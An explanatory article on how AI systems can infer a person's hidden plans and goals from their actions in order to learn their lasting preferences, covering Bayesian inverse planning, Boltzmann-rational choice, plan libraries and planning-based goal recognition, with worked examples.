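# Inferring a person's hidden plan in order to learn their preferences

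## What are a plan, a goal and a preference?

Preference learning is the study of how a computer system can estimate what a person values from their actions, such as purchases, ratings, corrections and requests. Plan recognition is the study of how a system can work out what a person is trying to do, and often the steps involved, from some of their actions. The two subjects overlap because much of what people do is a means to something else. Someone who buys flour and eggs on Saturday may not particularly like either, but may plan to bake a cake on Sunday. A shopping assistant that infers a liking for flour will keep offering them flour, even though they wanted it only for the cake.

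Software assistants have made this an everyday difficulty. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) begins with the request "Book a flight for my trip", which leaves out the origin, the destination and the price. An assistant can ask about the missing details or fill them in from earlier bookings. Filling them in works only if the earlier bookings show what the person likes, and a booking made to get to a funeral on time shows little of that.

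*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021), a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, uses "observer" to mean the system that does the inferring. An assistant that receives typed requests and star ratings is an observer in this sense, even though it doesn't literally watch anyone.

### Goals, plans and instrumental steps

A goal is an outcome that a person is trying to bring about. A plan is the set of steps and subgoals the person intends to use to reach it, given what they believe. Several papers in the survey use "goal recognition" and "plan recognition" interchangeably. Masters and Vered object to this because identifying a plan also identifies its goal, but an observer can know that a driver is heading for the airport without knowing which route they plan to take.

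The word "plan" can mean an abstract structure, roughly a specification of what to do in which circumstances, or the state of mind of someone who has settled on doing those things. The philosopher Michael Bratman notes this ambiguity in a footnote to *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). A lasagne recipe in a book is a plan in the abstract sense even if nobody ever cooks it. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) call the abstract structure a "recipe" and use "plan" only for the state of mind.

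To infer a person's plan, an observer needs to consider that person's state of mind, including any mistaken beliefs. The computer scientist Martha Pollack argued this in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), using the example of someone who wants to find out how a friend called Kathy is feeling. The caller plans to look up the hospital's number, ring it, ask for Kathy's room and say "How are you doing?", but doesn't know that Kathy has already gone home. The steps cannot reach the goal, but they are still the caller's plan, and an observer that considered only plans that work would never find it.

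In Pollack's definition, a person who has a plan holds three beliefs and three matching intentions. They believe that they can carry out each act, that carrying out all of them will achieve the goal, and that each act plays a role in the plan. They also intend to carry out each act, to achieve the goal by carrying out all of them, and for each act to play its role. If any of the beliefs is false, the plan is invalid, but it is still the person's plan.

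Bratman argues that we need intentions to explain what people do, in addition to their desires and their beliefs about how to satisfy them. His reason is that a person's intentions have to be consistent with each other, while their desires do not. For example, someone can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today even if they know they only have time for one, but it would be irrational for them to intend to do both.

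Intentions also shape later choices, which can mislead an observer trying to learn preferences from those choices. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) describes a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, because the traveller has not yet decided how to reach the airport. An afternoon limousine would do, but the traveller has also arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. The traveller therefore rules out the limousine without weighing its merits, and compares only a cab and a bus on speed, convenience and cost. An observer that sees the traveller take a cab and not the limousine might infer a dislike of limousines, even though the traveller never compared the two.

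People also tend to stick to their plans. Bratman imagines someone who has decided to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, then finds that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to buy the ticket anyway, even if the person would have chosen the concert on reconsidering. The purchase then reflects the earlier decision at least as much as a preference between the theatre and the concert at tonight's prices.

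*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) recounts Lucy Suchman's argument that a plan is a resource people draw on and depart from as circumstances unfold, rather than a script they execute. The paper also points out that people now give AI systems outcomes and constraints that match no predefined plan, so the observer often has no list of candidate plans to check a request against.

An instrumental step is something a person does or requests only because it leads to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a chain in which a person does A in order to do B, B in order to do C, and so on, until they reach something they do for its own sake. An observer can't tell from the act alone where it falls in the chain. Someone who kneads dough to make bread looks the same as someone who kneads it because they enjoy kneading. People also do some things intentionally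 but for no particular reason, so an observer that looks for a purpose behind every act will sometimes invent one.

### Preferences, reward functions and feedback

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, in which they rank X above Y. When X and Y are goods, the ranking can reverse if the person's plan changes. For example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. It is more useful to learn the person's underlying ranking of outcomes, which holds across many plans and situations. In the strict sense, "preference" means this lasting ranking.

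In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states altogether. On that definition, the person who bought flour preferred it to whatever else was on offer, and the shopping assistant made no mistake. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records, is that complex choices depend on beliefs as well as evaluations. For example, someone picks a university course because of what they expect it to lead to, and would pick another if their expectations were different. This reply seems right for any choice made as part of a plan.

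Yoon and colleagues' definition says that a preference must last across a user's sessions and not vary with each request. They also divide the details of a request into those that specify what the user is doing, such as destination and date, and those that specify how, such as price range and cabin class. They count only the "how" details as expressing preferences. This is a sensible first division, but plans also affect the "how" details. For example, a long stop between flights can look like a matter of travelling style when the traveller chose it because they have family in the city.

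A reward function represents a person's preferences numerically by giving each state or action a score. The observer cannot see this function, only the person's feedback, which is any signal they give about a system's behaviour, such as a rating, a correction, an instruction, or a choice between two answers. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply this setup to language models. Each user has an unobserved reward function over possible responses, and the system sees only which of two responses the user preferred on a given occasion. They criticise existing methods for mixing a user's stable traits with signals specific to the occasion. A plan can be specific to an occasion, as can a mood or a topic.

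### A mathematical model of choice

Most work on inferring goals and rewards starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of someone making a series of choices under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states (where a traveller is, what time it is, how much money is left), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. It is closer to Bratman's sense of a plan as an abstract structure than to his sense of a plan as a state of mind, because it covers states that the person will never reach and contains no beliefs or intentions.

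The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{action } a \text{ taken first, in state } s\,\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The difference between reward and $Q$ is the difference between ends and means. Six hours in an airport may carry a negative reward in themselves and still have a high $Q$, because lunch with a sister comes out of them. To mistake an instrumental step for a preference is to read a high $Q$ as a high reward.

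People do not reliably take the action with the highest $Q$, so researchers usually assume that better actions are merely likelier. The commonest form of the assumption is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))} \;\propto\; \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

The number $\beta$ measures consistency. As *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) explains, choices are essentially random when $\beta$ is near zero and follow $Q$ more closely as $\beta$ increases. For example, suppose a traveller is choosing between two flights and $\beta$ is 0.02 per euro. If one flight is worth 110 euros more to the traveller overall than the other, the rule gives it a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or 0.90. If it is worth 147 euros less, the probability is 0.05. If $\beta$ is halved, these probabilities move closer to 0.5, to 0.75 and 0.19.

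The rule goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites a derivation in which it is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy, set by $\beta$, for finding out which are good. The paper also mentions the economist Gérard Debreu's old objection that options which ought to be irrelevant affect the result. If the worse flight is listed twice under two flight numbers, for instance, the probability of choosing the better one drops from 0.90 to 0.82, though the traveller's real choice is the same.

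*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) identifies a more practical weakness, which is that the probability of an action depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to work out. Under the rule, a traveller who overlooked a good flight on the fourth page of results looks like one who did not much want it.

### Running the model backwards

The choice rule runs from what a person wants to what they will probably do. An observer has to go the other way, and Bayes' rule is the means. For each hypothesis $h$ about the person, multiply the prior (how probable $h$ was before the choice) by the likelihood (how probable the choice is if $h$ is true), then divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses:

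$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The result is the posterior, the probability of $h$ after the choice. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used this inversion to describe how people work out one another's goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), the same three researchers call the method Bayesian inverse planning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to get a probability distribution over them from prior knowledge and an expert's actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, so a correction is evidence about the reward in the same way an action is.

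The inference can be no better than the model of choice it uses. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the strong claim that if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour. The inference also depends on which hypotheses the observer starts with, and a small example shows how much.

### The flight through Lisbon

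A traveller books a flight with a six-hour stop in Lisbon, although a direct flight was 60 euros cheaper. The booking assistant considers three explanations, which are treated as mutually exclusive for simplicity. The traveller may be planning to meet a sister in Lisbon (prior probability 0.10), may enjoy long stops in general (0.02), or neither (0.88). The traveller would choose this flight with probability 0.9 under either of the first two explanations and 0.05 under the third.

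| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this choice | Product | Posterior | Posterior with no plan hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to meet a sister | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 59% | – |
| Enjoys long stops | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 12% | 29% |
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 29% | 71% |

The products add up to 0.152, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. The sister becomes the leading explanation even though she started at one in ten. She remains five times as probable as a taste for long stops, the ratio set by the priors, because both explanations predict the booking equally well. Halving $\beta$ would change the likelihoods to 0.75 and 0.19, and the sister would then reach only about 30%.

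A designer who builds an assistant to learn only tastes leaves out the plan hypothesis. Renormalising the two remaining products, 0.018 and 0.044, then raises the probability of "enjoys long stops" from 12% to 29%, even though the traveller has done nothing new.

Suppose that most people would count six hours in an airport as a nuisance worth 87 euros. The extra fare is 60 euros, so for them the Lisbon flight is 147 euros worse than the direct one, which is where the 0.05 came from. A traveller who loves long stops values the six hours at 170 euros, so the Lisbon flight is 110 euros better. The traveller with a sister dislikes the hours as much as most people do but values the visit at 257 euros, so the Lisbon flight is again 110 euros better. The $Q$ and the 0.9 are the same for both travellers, but the rewards behind them are quite different.

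The next trip goes through Frankfurt, where the traveller knows nobody. The assistant that kept the plan hypothesis values a six-hour stop there at $0.118 \times 170 - 0.882 \times 87$, or about −57 euros, so it will book one only if it saves more than 57 euros. The assistant without the hypothesis values the stop at about −12 euros, so it books one that saves 30. The traveller, who only wanted to see a sister, ends up 57 euros worse off than on the direct flight, because the stop saves 30 euros but is worth −87 to them.

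## Why would learning preferences depend on knowing the plan?

The traveller with a sister in Lisbon is one case of a more general argument, which goes like this:

1. Much of what people do is instrumental.
2. An instrumental step usually fits several different preferences.
3. Those preferences lead to different choices once circumstances change.
4. So an observer that ignores plans will generalise wrongly when circumstances change.

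*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Both explanations predict the same choice as long as the menu stays the same. If a healthy ice cream comes on the market, an assistant that has inferred a taste for vegetables will keep cooking them, even if Alice was eating them only for her health.

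Much behaviour is instrumental, and different rewards can lead to the same choice, as in the Lisbon flight example. How much this matters depends on how much circumstances change. In a canteen that only ever serves those two dishes, an assistant can order well for Alice without knowing why she eats vegetables.

One common method of preference learning makes this mistake systematically. People compare two short sequences of behaviour, and the program assumes that they choose by adding up the rewards inside each sequence. But people also think about what each sequence will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, and each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward of a state equals its long-run value plus a constant. The program then treats every means as an end. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of reward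 and value.

Even a small reward wrongly given to a step towards a goal can do a lot of damage. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 100, the step just before it is worth −1, and the goal can be reached only once every 100 moves. An agent that keeps going gets $(100-1)/100$, or about 1 per move. If the learned reward instead gives the preceding step a score of 5, because people approve of where it leads, staying on that step scores 5 per move, while carrying on scores only $(100+5)/100$. The agent therefore stays there forever, and the person gets −1 per move. Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder. The damage is this severe only when the goal is hard to revisit and the step towards it is easy to repeat. In other cases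 it can be minor, as when an assistant wrongly infers that a person wants flour for its own sake and mostly just wastes some flour.

### Ninety-nine days of a boring task

An observer's record of predictions may not reveal the mistake. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who models this person as simply enjoying boring tasks would predict 99 of the 100 days correctly.

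A perfect model of the plan would get all 100 days right, but a model with the right goal and a small error elsewhere can easily do worse than 99. For example, if it wrongly predicts a day off every fortnight, it gets seven days wrong and scores 93%. A program that selects models by accuracy will then choose the one with the false preference. Steinhardt and Evans's general point is about misspecification, a mismatch between the observer's model of how people behave and how they actually behave. A large error about what someone values may barely change the accuracy of the predictions, especially when the goal is far off.

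If a short cut lets the person reach the goal on day 60, the false model wrongly predicts that they will carry on with the boring task, because it doesn't include the goal. So the mistake matters even to someone who only wants to predict behaviour.

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Someone studying for an exam studies differently from someone who enjoys studying, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better. It might then win on a finer measure than accuracy, such as the log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. The log score does help the true model here, but leaves it only a little room for error. If the false model gives 99% to the boring task every day, it scores $99\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01$, or about −5.6. A plan model that gives 95% to the right action every day scores $100\ln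 0.95$, or about −5.1, and wins. At 94% it scores −6.2 and loses.

Steinhardt and Evans reply with an example from the history of language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Researchers expected models built on such trees to predict text better than models that treat a sentence as a string of words, but the tree-based models did worse. Steinhardt and Evans think that models of people's plans could disappoint in the same way.

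Later results only partly support this reply. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, still found that a plain model had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the best tree-based model (17.3 against 18.1). The tree-based figure is an upper bound, so the real gap may be smaller or even reversed. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, found that a tree-based model had lower perplexity than a plain one when both had 100 million parameters (14.7 against 15.4), but the gap nearly closed at 500 million (13.9 against 14.0). At a billion, the best tree-based model had no clear advantage on practical tasks over a plain model that used about the same amount of computation.

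At 500 million parameters, the two models had almost equal perplexity, but the tree-based model scored 83% and the plain one 72% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. So the model with the right structure no longer predicts worse on average, but average prediction is a poor way to detect that structure. For plans, this suggests testing an observer when a plan and a taste predict different behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans likewise suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function.

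High accuracy can also hide a weakness in navigation models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next turn of taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal. But for a model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The researchers concluded that their models, including one trained on random routes, had not learned the street map.

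Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) have since looked inside the model trained on random routes and found an accurate map. The model's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position on that map. It learned this structure just by predicting the next turn, which counts against the view that designers must build hidden structure into an observer. But each ride in the training data listed its destination first, and an observer is rarely told where a person is going.

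### Short records of many people

Steinhardt and Evans also note that the available data often doesn't show anyone's plan unfolding. Plans are easier to see in records that follow each person for a long time, which econometricians call panel data. Internet services more often have short records of many different people, which resemble repeated cross-sections. A user reading course notes and another applying for internships may have different plans, or be at different stages of the same one.

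Election polls have the same problem. If a new sample of voters shows support for Hillary Clinton up by 2 percentage points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Pollsters can't distinguish these cases because they never ask the same voter twice.

Some companies have long records of individual users, but these leave out most of what happens offline. A student's visits to Wikipedia over 99 days of studying will be in the record, but the exam on day 100 may not be.

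AI systems can now get longer and richer records by watching a person's screen. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a system that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days each. A language model grouped the observations, inferred motives from the groups, and then inferred broader motives from those. In a separate test, raters scored these inferences higher than an earlier method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), on a scale from −3 to 3. When the inferred motives guided an AI agent, the 12 participants judged its actions significantly better at meeting their underlying needs and just as immediately useful. These results are encouraging, but a few days of screenshots would miss most of a hundred-day plan and anything the person did away from the computer.

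### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that algorithms should infer people's mental states and not only predict their behaviour. They call a task an inversion problem when its aim depends on a mental state that the data doesn't record and that must be inferred from behaviour.

Their main example is a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he or she keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always get eaten and gradually replaces the small bags with large ones. It correctly predicts that the owner will eat them all, but the large bags ruin the owner's plan to eat less.

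More data of the same kind would improve the pantry's predictions but wouldn't fix this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the problem to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return to a submarine. To turn that time into a distance, the crew need to know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity, and more echoes can't replace this knowledge. Similarly, an observer can't infer mental states from behaviour without a model of how those states produce it.

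Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022). For white users in the United States, the news feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower, even though users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. The tool that suggests new friends didn't show this pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think the two tools differed because people choose friends deliberately but scroll through posts almost automatically, so the feed learned from their automatic reactions.

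This is a strong case for modelling the mind, but only some of it concerns plans. The small bags of Doritos are part of a plan, but biased scrolling and tiredness are not. Radiologists, for example, may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. An observer that explained all such behaviour by hidden plans would make a new mistake, inferring plans that don't exist.

Kleinberg and colleagues admit that they know of no formal techniques for combining psychology with machine learning to solve inversion problems, but they argue that even a partial solution is useful. Search engines, for instance, improved when their designers allowed for people's habit of clicking the top result. A pantry designed to account for several possible reasons for eating Doritos would already be better than one designed to account only for taste.

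### Approaches that avoid inferring the plan

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes imitating a person's behaviour from learning their preferences. For imitation, the inferred preferences can be wrong as long as they help the system copy the behaviour. Imitation works well when the system has the same abilities as the person and faces the same situations. But as Steinhardt and Evans point out, a software agent would never perform most of the actions people perform in books and videos, so it often has nothing to copy directly.

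Developers can also train a system directly on people's choices between finished results, without modelling why they chose as they did. The best argument for this is that the person has already done the planning. When someone tastes two cakes and picks one, an observer can learn which they prefer without working out what the flour was for. The argument is weaker when people judge something unfinished, such as the first step of a long task, because they have to guess what it will lead to. Their ratings then mix reward with expected value, as in Marklund and colleagues' proof.

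In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a more modest aim, narrow value learning. A narrow value learner would learn only the subgoals and instrumental values a person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious value learner would learn the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. Christiano finds the narrow aim more tractable because people are often uncertain or inconsistent about what they want in the long term.

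Christiano also thinks narrow learning could achieve more than it seems to. People have some very general instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they themselves want. A system that pursued these goals could serve people's long-term values without having learned them. But he concedes that narrow learning may not be enough in the end, because capable machines will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use them.

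Narrow value learning still involves the person's plan, since the subgoals it learns are parts of one, but it avoids learning their lasting preferences. Its weakness is that a subgoal can become pointless. If a person wants an appointment on Tuesday to sign a form, and the form turns out not to need a signature, a system that has learned only the subgoal will arrange the appointment anyway.

### Three readings of "prerequisite"

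On the strictest reading, an observer can learn preferences only after identifying the plan. Zhao and colleagues' agent works roughly in this order, inferring motives from computer use and then choosing actions to suit them. This order is convenient, but any mistake about the plan carries over into everything the observer learns next.

A weaker reading is that the observer has to infer plans and preferences together. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed a method that does something close to this. It assumes that people score a sequence of states and actions by

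$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step and $V(s_T)$ is how much reward the person expects to follow from the final state. The program estimates both $r$ and $V$ from the person's choices. For example, a chess player who likes to capture the opponent's queen may only want to win. The program can then give the capture a high $V$ and no reward of its own.

The method can also work when the person's beliefs are mistaken. Suppose someone guiding a robot to a treasure prefers to move it left because they wrongly think it will leave the grid there and reappear on the right, near the treasure. An observer that assumes their beliefs are correct will infer that they like the left-hand edge. The program instead puts the mistake into $V$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. Marklund and Van Roy prove that any pair of $r$ and $V$ that fits all the person's choices gives the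 right long-term preferences, provided that the choices follow from one consistent picture of the future, even if that picture is wrong. The result also shows that an observer may not need the whole plan, since $V$ records how much good the player expects from capturing the queen but not which moves come next.

Inferring beliefs and goals together can take a lot of computation. *MindZero* (2026) explains that there may be infinitely many hypotheses, and that the program must work out what a person with those beliefs and goals would do to test each one.

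On the weakest reading, knowing the plan helps but isn't necessary, because enough varied behaviour could substitute for it. The taxi model trained on random routes supports this to some extent. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, 97% of its routes stayed valid even when random turns replaced half of its choices. Similarly, the editor of the series in which Steinhardt and Evans's post appeared notes that short records would not matter if the observer had the person's entire policy, which would include what they do when a short cut appears. The policy would show what the person will do, but not always what they value, as with a smoker who would go on smoking in any circumstances.

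The 99-day example supports the joint reading better than the strict one. The observer has to consider possible plans when it estimates preferences, but it doesn't have to be sure which plan is right. The assistant in the Lisbon example avoided a bad booking even though it gave the sister a probability of only 59%.

### The circularity

The strict reading is also circular, because programs that recognise plans usually start from known costs, while programs that learn costs usually start from a known way of planning. For example, if someone walks past the river on a route five minutes longer than necessary, a program may infer that they are going to the pharmacy on the way, but only if it assumes that they don't enjoy the extra walk. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the most common assumptions about how people plan: that they always choose the best action, that they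 are Boltzmann-rational, or that they follow a related rule called causal entropy maximisation. It points out that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

The detour shows only that the errand and the pleasure of the river were together worth at least about five minutes to the walker. An observer that knows there was no errand can infer that the walker likes the river, and one that knows the walker finds walking a nuisance can infer an errand. An observer that knows neither can't separate the two motives. This is harder still if the observer doesn't know what the walker believes about their surroundings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that methods for inferring rewards generally take the environment as given, and that none is designed to infer a person's whole mental state from behaviour alone.

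An observer can break the circle with outside information. It can start with prior probabilities for both errands and tastes, watch which way the person walks when the pharmacy is closed, or ask them. This information has to be good because, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, even a tiny flaw in the assumed model of behaviour can badly distort the rewards a program infers. An observer with a slightly wrong model of how people plan may therefore badly misjudge their preferences.

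## How do programs recognise a plan from actions?

A plan recognition program starts with some of a person's actions and a description of what people can do in that setting. It returns the goals, and sometimes the whole plans, that could explain those actions.

In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished two kinds of plan recognition. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches someone go about their business, as if through a keyhole, and gets no help from them. In intended recognition, the person acts so as to make their intentions clear. For example, someone who asks an assistant for a flight with six hours in Lisbon wants it to recognise that the stop matters, but if they just click on such a flight, the assistant has to guess. Typed requests mostly involve intended recognition, while purchases and browsing mostly involve keyhole recognition. Most of the methods below were designed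 for keyhole recognition.

### Libraries of known plans

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed a general method that framed much of the later work. The observer has a library of plans, arranged as a hierarchy. At the top are activities that aren't steps in anything else, and below them are their steps. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, illustrates the method with a library of four activities:

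| Activity | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunting | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | Get a gun, go to the bank |
| Cashing a cheque | Go to the bank |

Suppose the observer sees someone get a gun. The library lists this as a step in hunting and in robbing a bank, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for getting a gun, so the observer can't conclude anything about the person's plan from the library alone. Kautz therefore also assumes that the library is complete, meaning that every step belongs to some activity in it. The observer can then conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank.

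Next, the observer sees the same person go to the bank. A robbery would explain both steps, but so would going hunting and cashing a cheque. The program assumes that the person is engaged in as few activities as possible, so it concludes that this is a robbery. If later evidence rules out a robbery, it falls back on hunting and cashing a cheque. When several explanations involve equally few activities, it concludes only what they have in common.

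Every conclusion this method reaches follows by deduction from stated assumptions, so a designer can tell which assumption caused a mistake. Here the mistake comes from the preference for few activities, which ignores how rare bank robberies are. The assumption that the library is complete is also hard to satisfy. Kautz recommends the method for stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list in advance every way of reaching a goal.

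Even the right plan leaves some of a person's behaviour unexplained. In another of Kautz's examples, someone who plans to buy food walks to the A&P supermarket on Franklin Street. The plan explains why they went to a supermarket, but not why they chose that one or why they walked. Kautz raises this as a difficulty for theories in which a plan has to imply the observed actions. But the unexplained details are useful to an observer trying to learn preferences. If the person could have driven, their walking is better evidence that they like walking than their trip is that they like supermarkets, because the plan already explains the trip.

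### Adding probabilities

A robbery looks implausible as an explanation once we consider how common each activity is. Suppose that on a given day one person in 100 goes hunting, one in 10 cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, one person in 1,000 does both, so a person is a thousand times as likely to do both by coincidence as to rob a bank.

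Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, built a program that infers plans from actions. It uses general knowledge to construct a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event has a probability that depends on the events linked to it. It then finds the most probable plans. When all the plans are about equally common, explanations with fewer plans tend to be more probable, because each extra plan multiplies the total by another probability below one.

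*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) models how a person carries out plans over time. At any moment the person has a set of pending actions, which they could do next because the earlier steps are complete. When they do one, it is removed from the set and any actions it makes possible are added. The program works backwards from the observed actions to the plans that would have made those actions pending.

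This lets the program learn from what a person hasn't done. In the paper's main example, an operator on a space station opens a panel and starts a generator. Both steps belong to a plan for more electrical power and to a plan for more oxygen. The program gives each plan a probability of 64% (the two add up to more than 100% because the operator may be pursuing both). The oxygen plan has one further step, starting the oxygen generator. When the operator checks the temperature instead, the probability of the oxygen plan drops to 48%, then to 31% when they turn up the thermostat. Someone who wanted oxygen would probably have started the oxygen generator by then. Kautz and Allen's method cannot reason like this because it cannot represent that an action has not happened yet.

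Goldman and colleagues' model also allows for actions that people do for their own sake, by giving each such action its own probability of being done for no further purpose. For example, operators with nothing else to do often glance at the temperature. If idle glances are common, a glance is weak evidence of a plan to warm the station. A program that treated every glance as part of such a plan would infer that plan with certainty from a single glance.

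An assistant has to avoid treating its own actions as evidence of the person's plan. Goldman and colleagues describe two plans that share a first step, and each has a probability of 67% once the person has taken that step. If the person then takes the second step of one plan, that plan becomes certain, but if the program takes the step for them, the probability stays at 67%. By the same logic, a travel assistant that reserves a hotel unasked shouldn't count the reservation as a sign that the person is planning a holiday.

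### Planning to every possible goal

Someone has to write a plan library by hand, and in many settings it could never be complete. Masters and Sardina (2019) point out in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that the number of ways to cross a city is potentially infinite. An alternative is to give the observer a planner, a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. The designer supplies the rules of the setting, the starting situation and a list of candidate goals, and the planner works out plans as needed.

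Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, introduced a strict version of this idea. It keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for that goal includes all the observed actions in order. In one example, a person is rearranging six lettered blocks into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the person take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Each word takes at least 14 moves, but only "tray" can be built in 14 moves that include those three, so the program returns "tray".

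People often waste a step, and in the strict version one wasted step can eliminate the true goal, or every goal. The same researchers fixed this a year later. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), rank the goals by probability instead of eliminating them. Their method has four steps:

1. For each candidate goal $G$, find the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ and includes the observed actions $O$ in order. Call this $c(G,O)$. The plan can include other actions in between, so the observer need not have seen everything.
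2. Find the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ without complying with the observations. Call this $c(G,\bar{O})$.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first, and turn the difference into a likelihood with a logistic function.
4. Combine the likelihoods with the prior probabilities of the goals, using Bayes' rule.

The formulas for the third step are

$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O}), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\,\Delta(G,O))}$$

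This is the Boltzmann-rational rule with just two options: the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't. A plan's value is the negative of its cost, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably the person picks the lower-cost option.

An ordinary planner has no built-in way to check whether a plan matches the observed actions, so Ramírez and Geffner add a flag to the rules of the setting. The flag switches on once a plan has included all the observed actions in order. They then use the planner to find two optimal plans for reaching the goal, one that ends with the flag on and one that ends with it off.

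Suppose that there are two goals with equal priors, that $\beta$ is 1, and that the planner finds these costs:

| Goal | Cost complying | Cost not complying | Difference | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.881 | 98% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.018 | 2% |

The observed actions save 2 for someone heading for A but waste 4 for someone heading for B. B would have to start out about 49 times as probable as A for the two to end up equally probable. The result also depends on $\beta$, which sets how consistent the observer takes people to be. With $\beta$ at 0.25, A's posterior falls to 70%.

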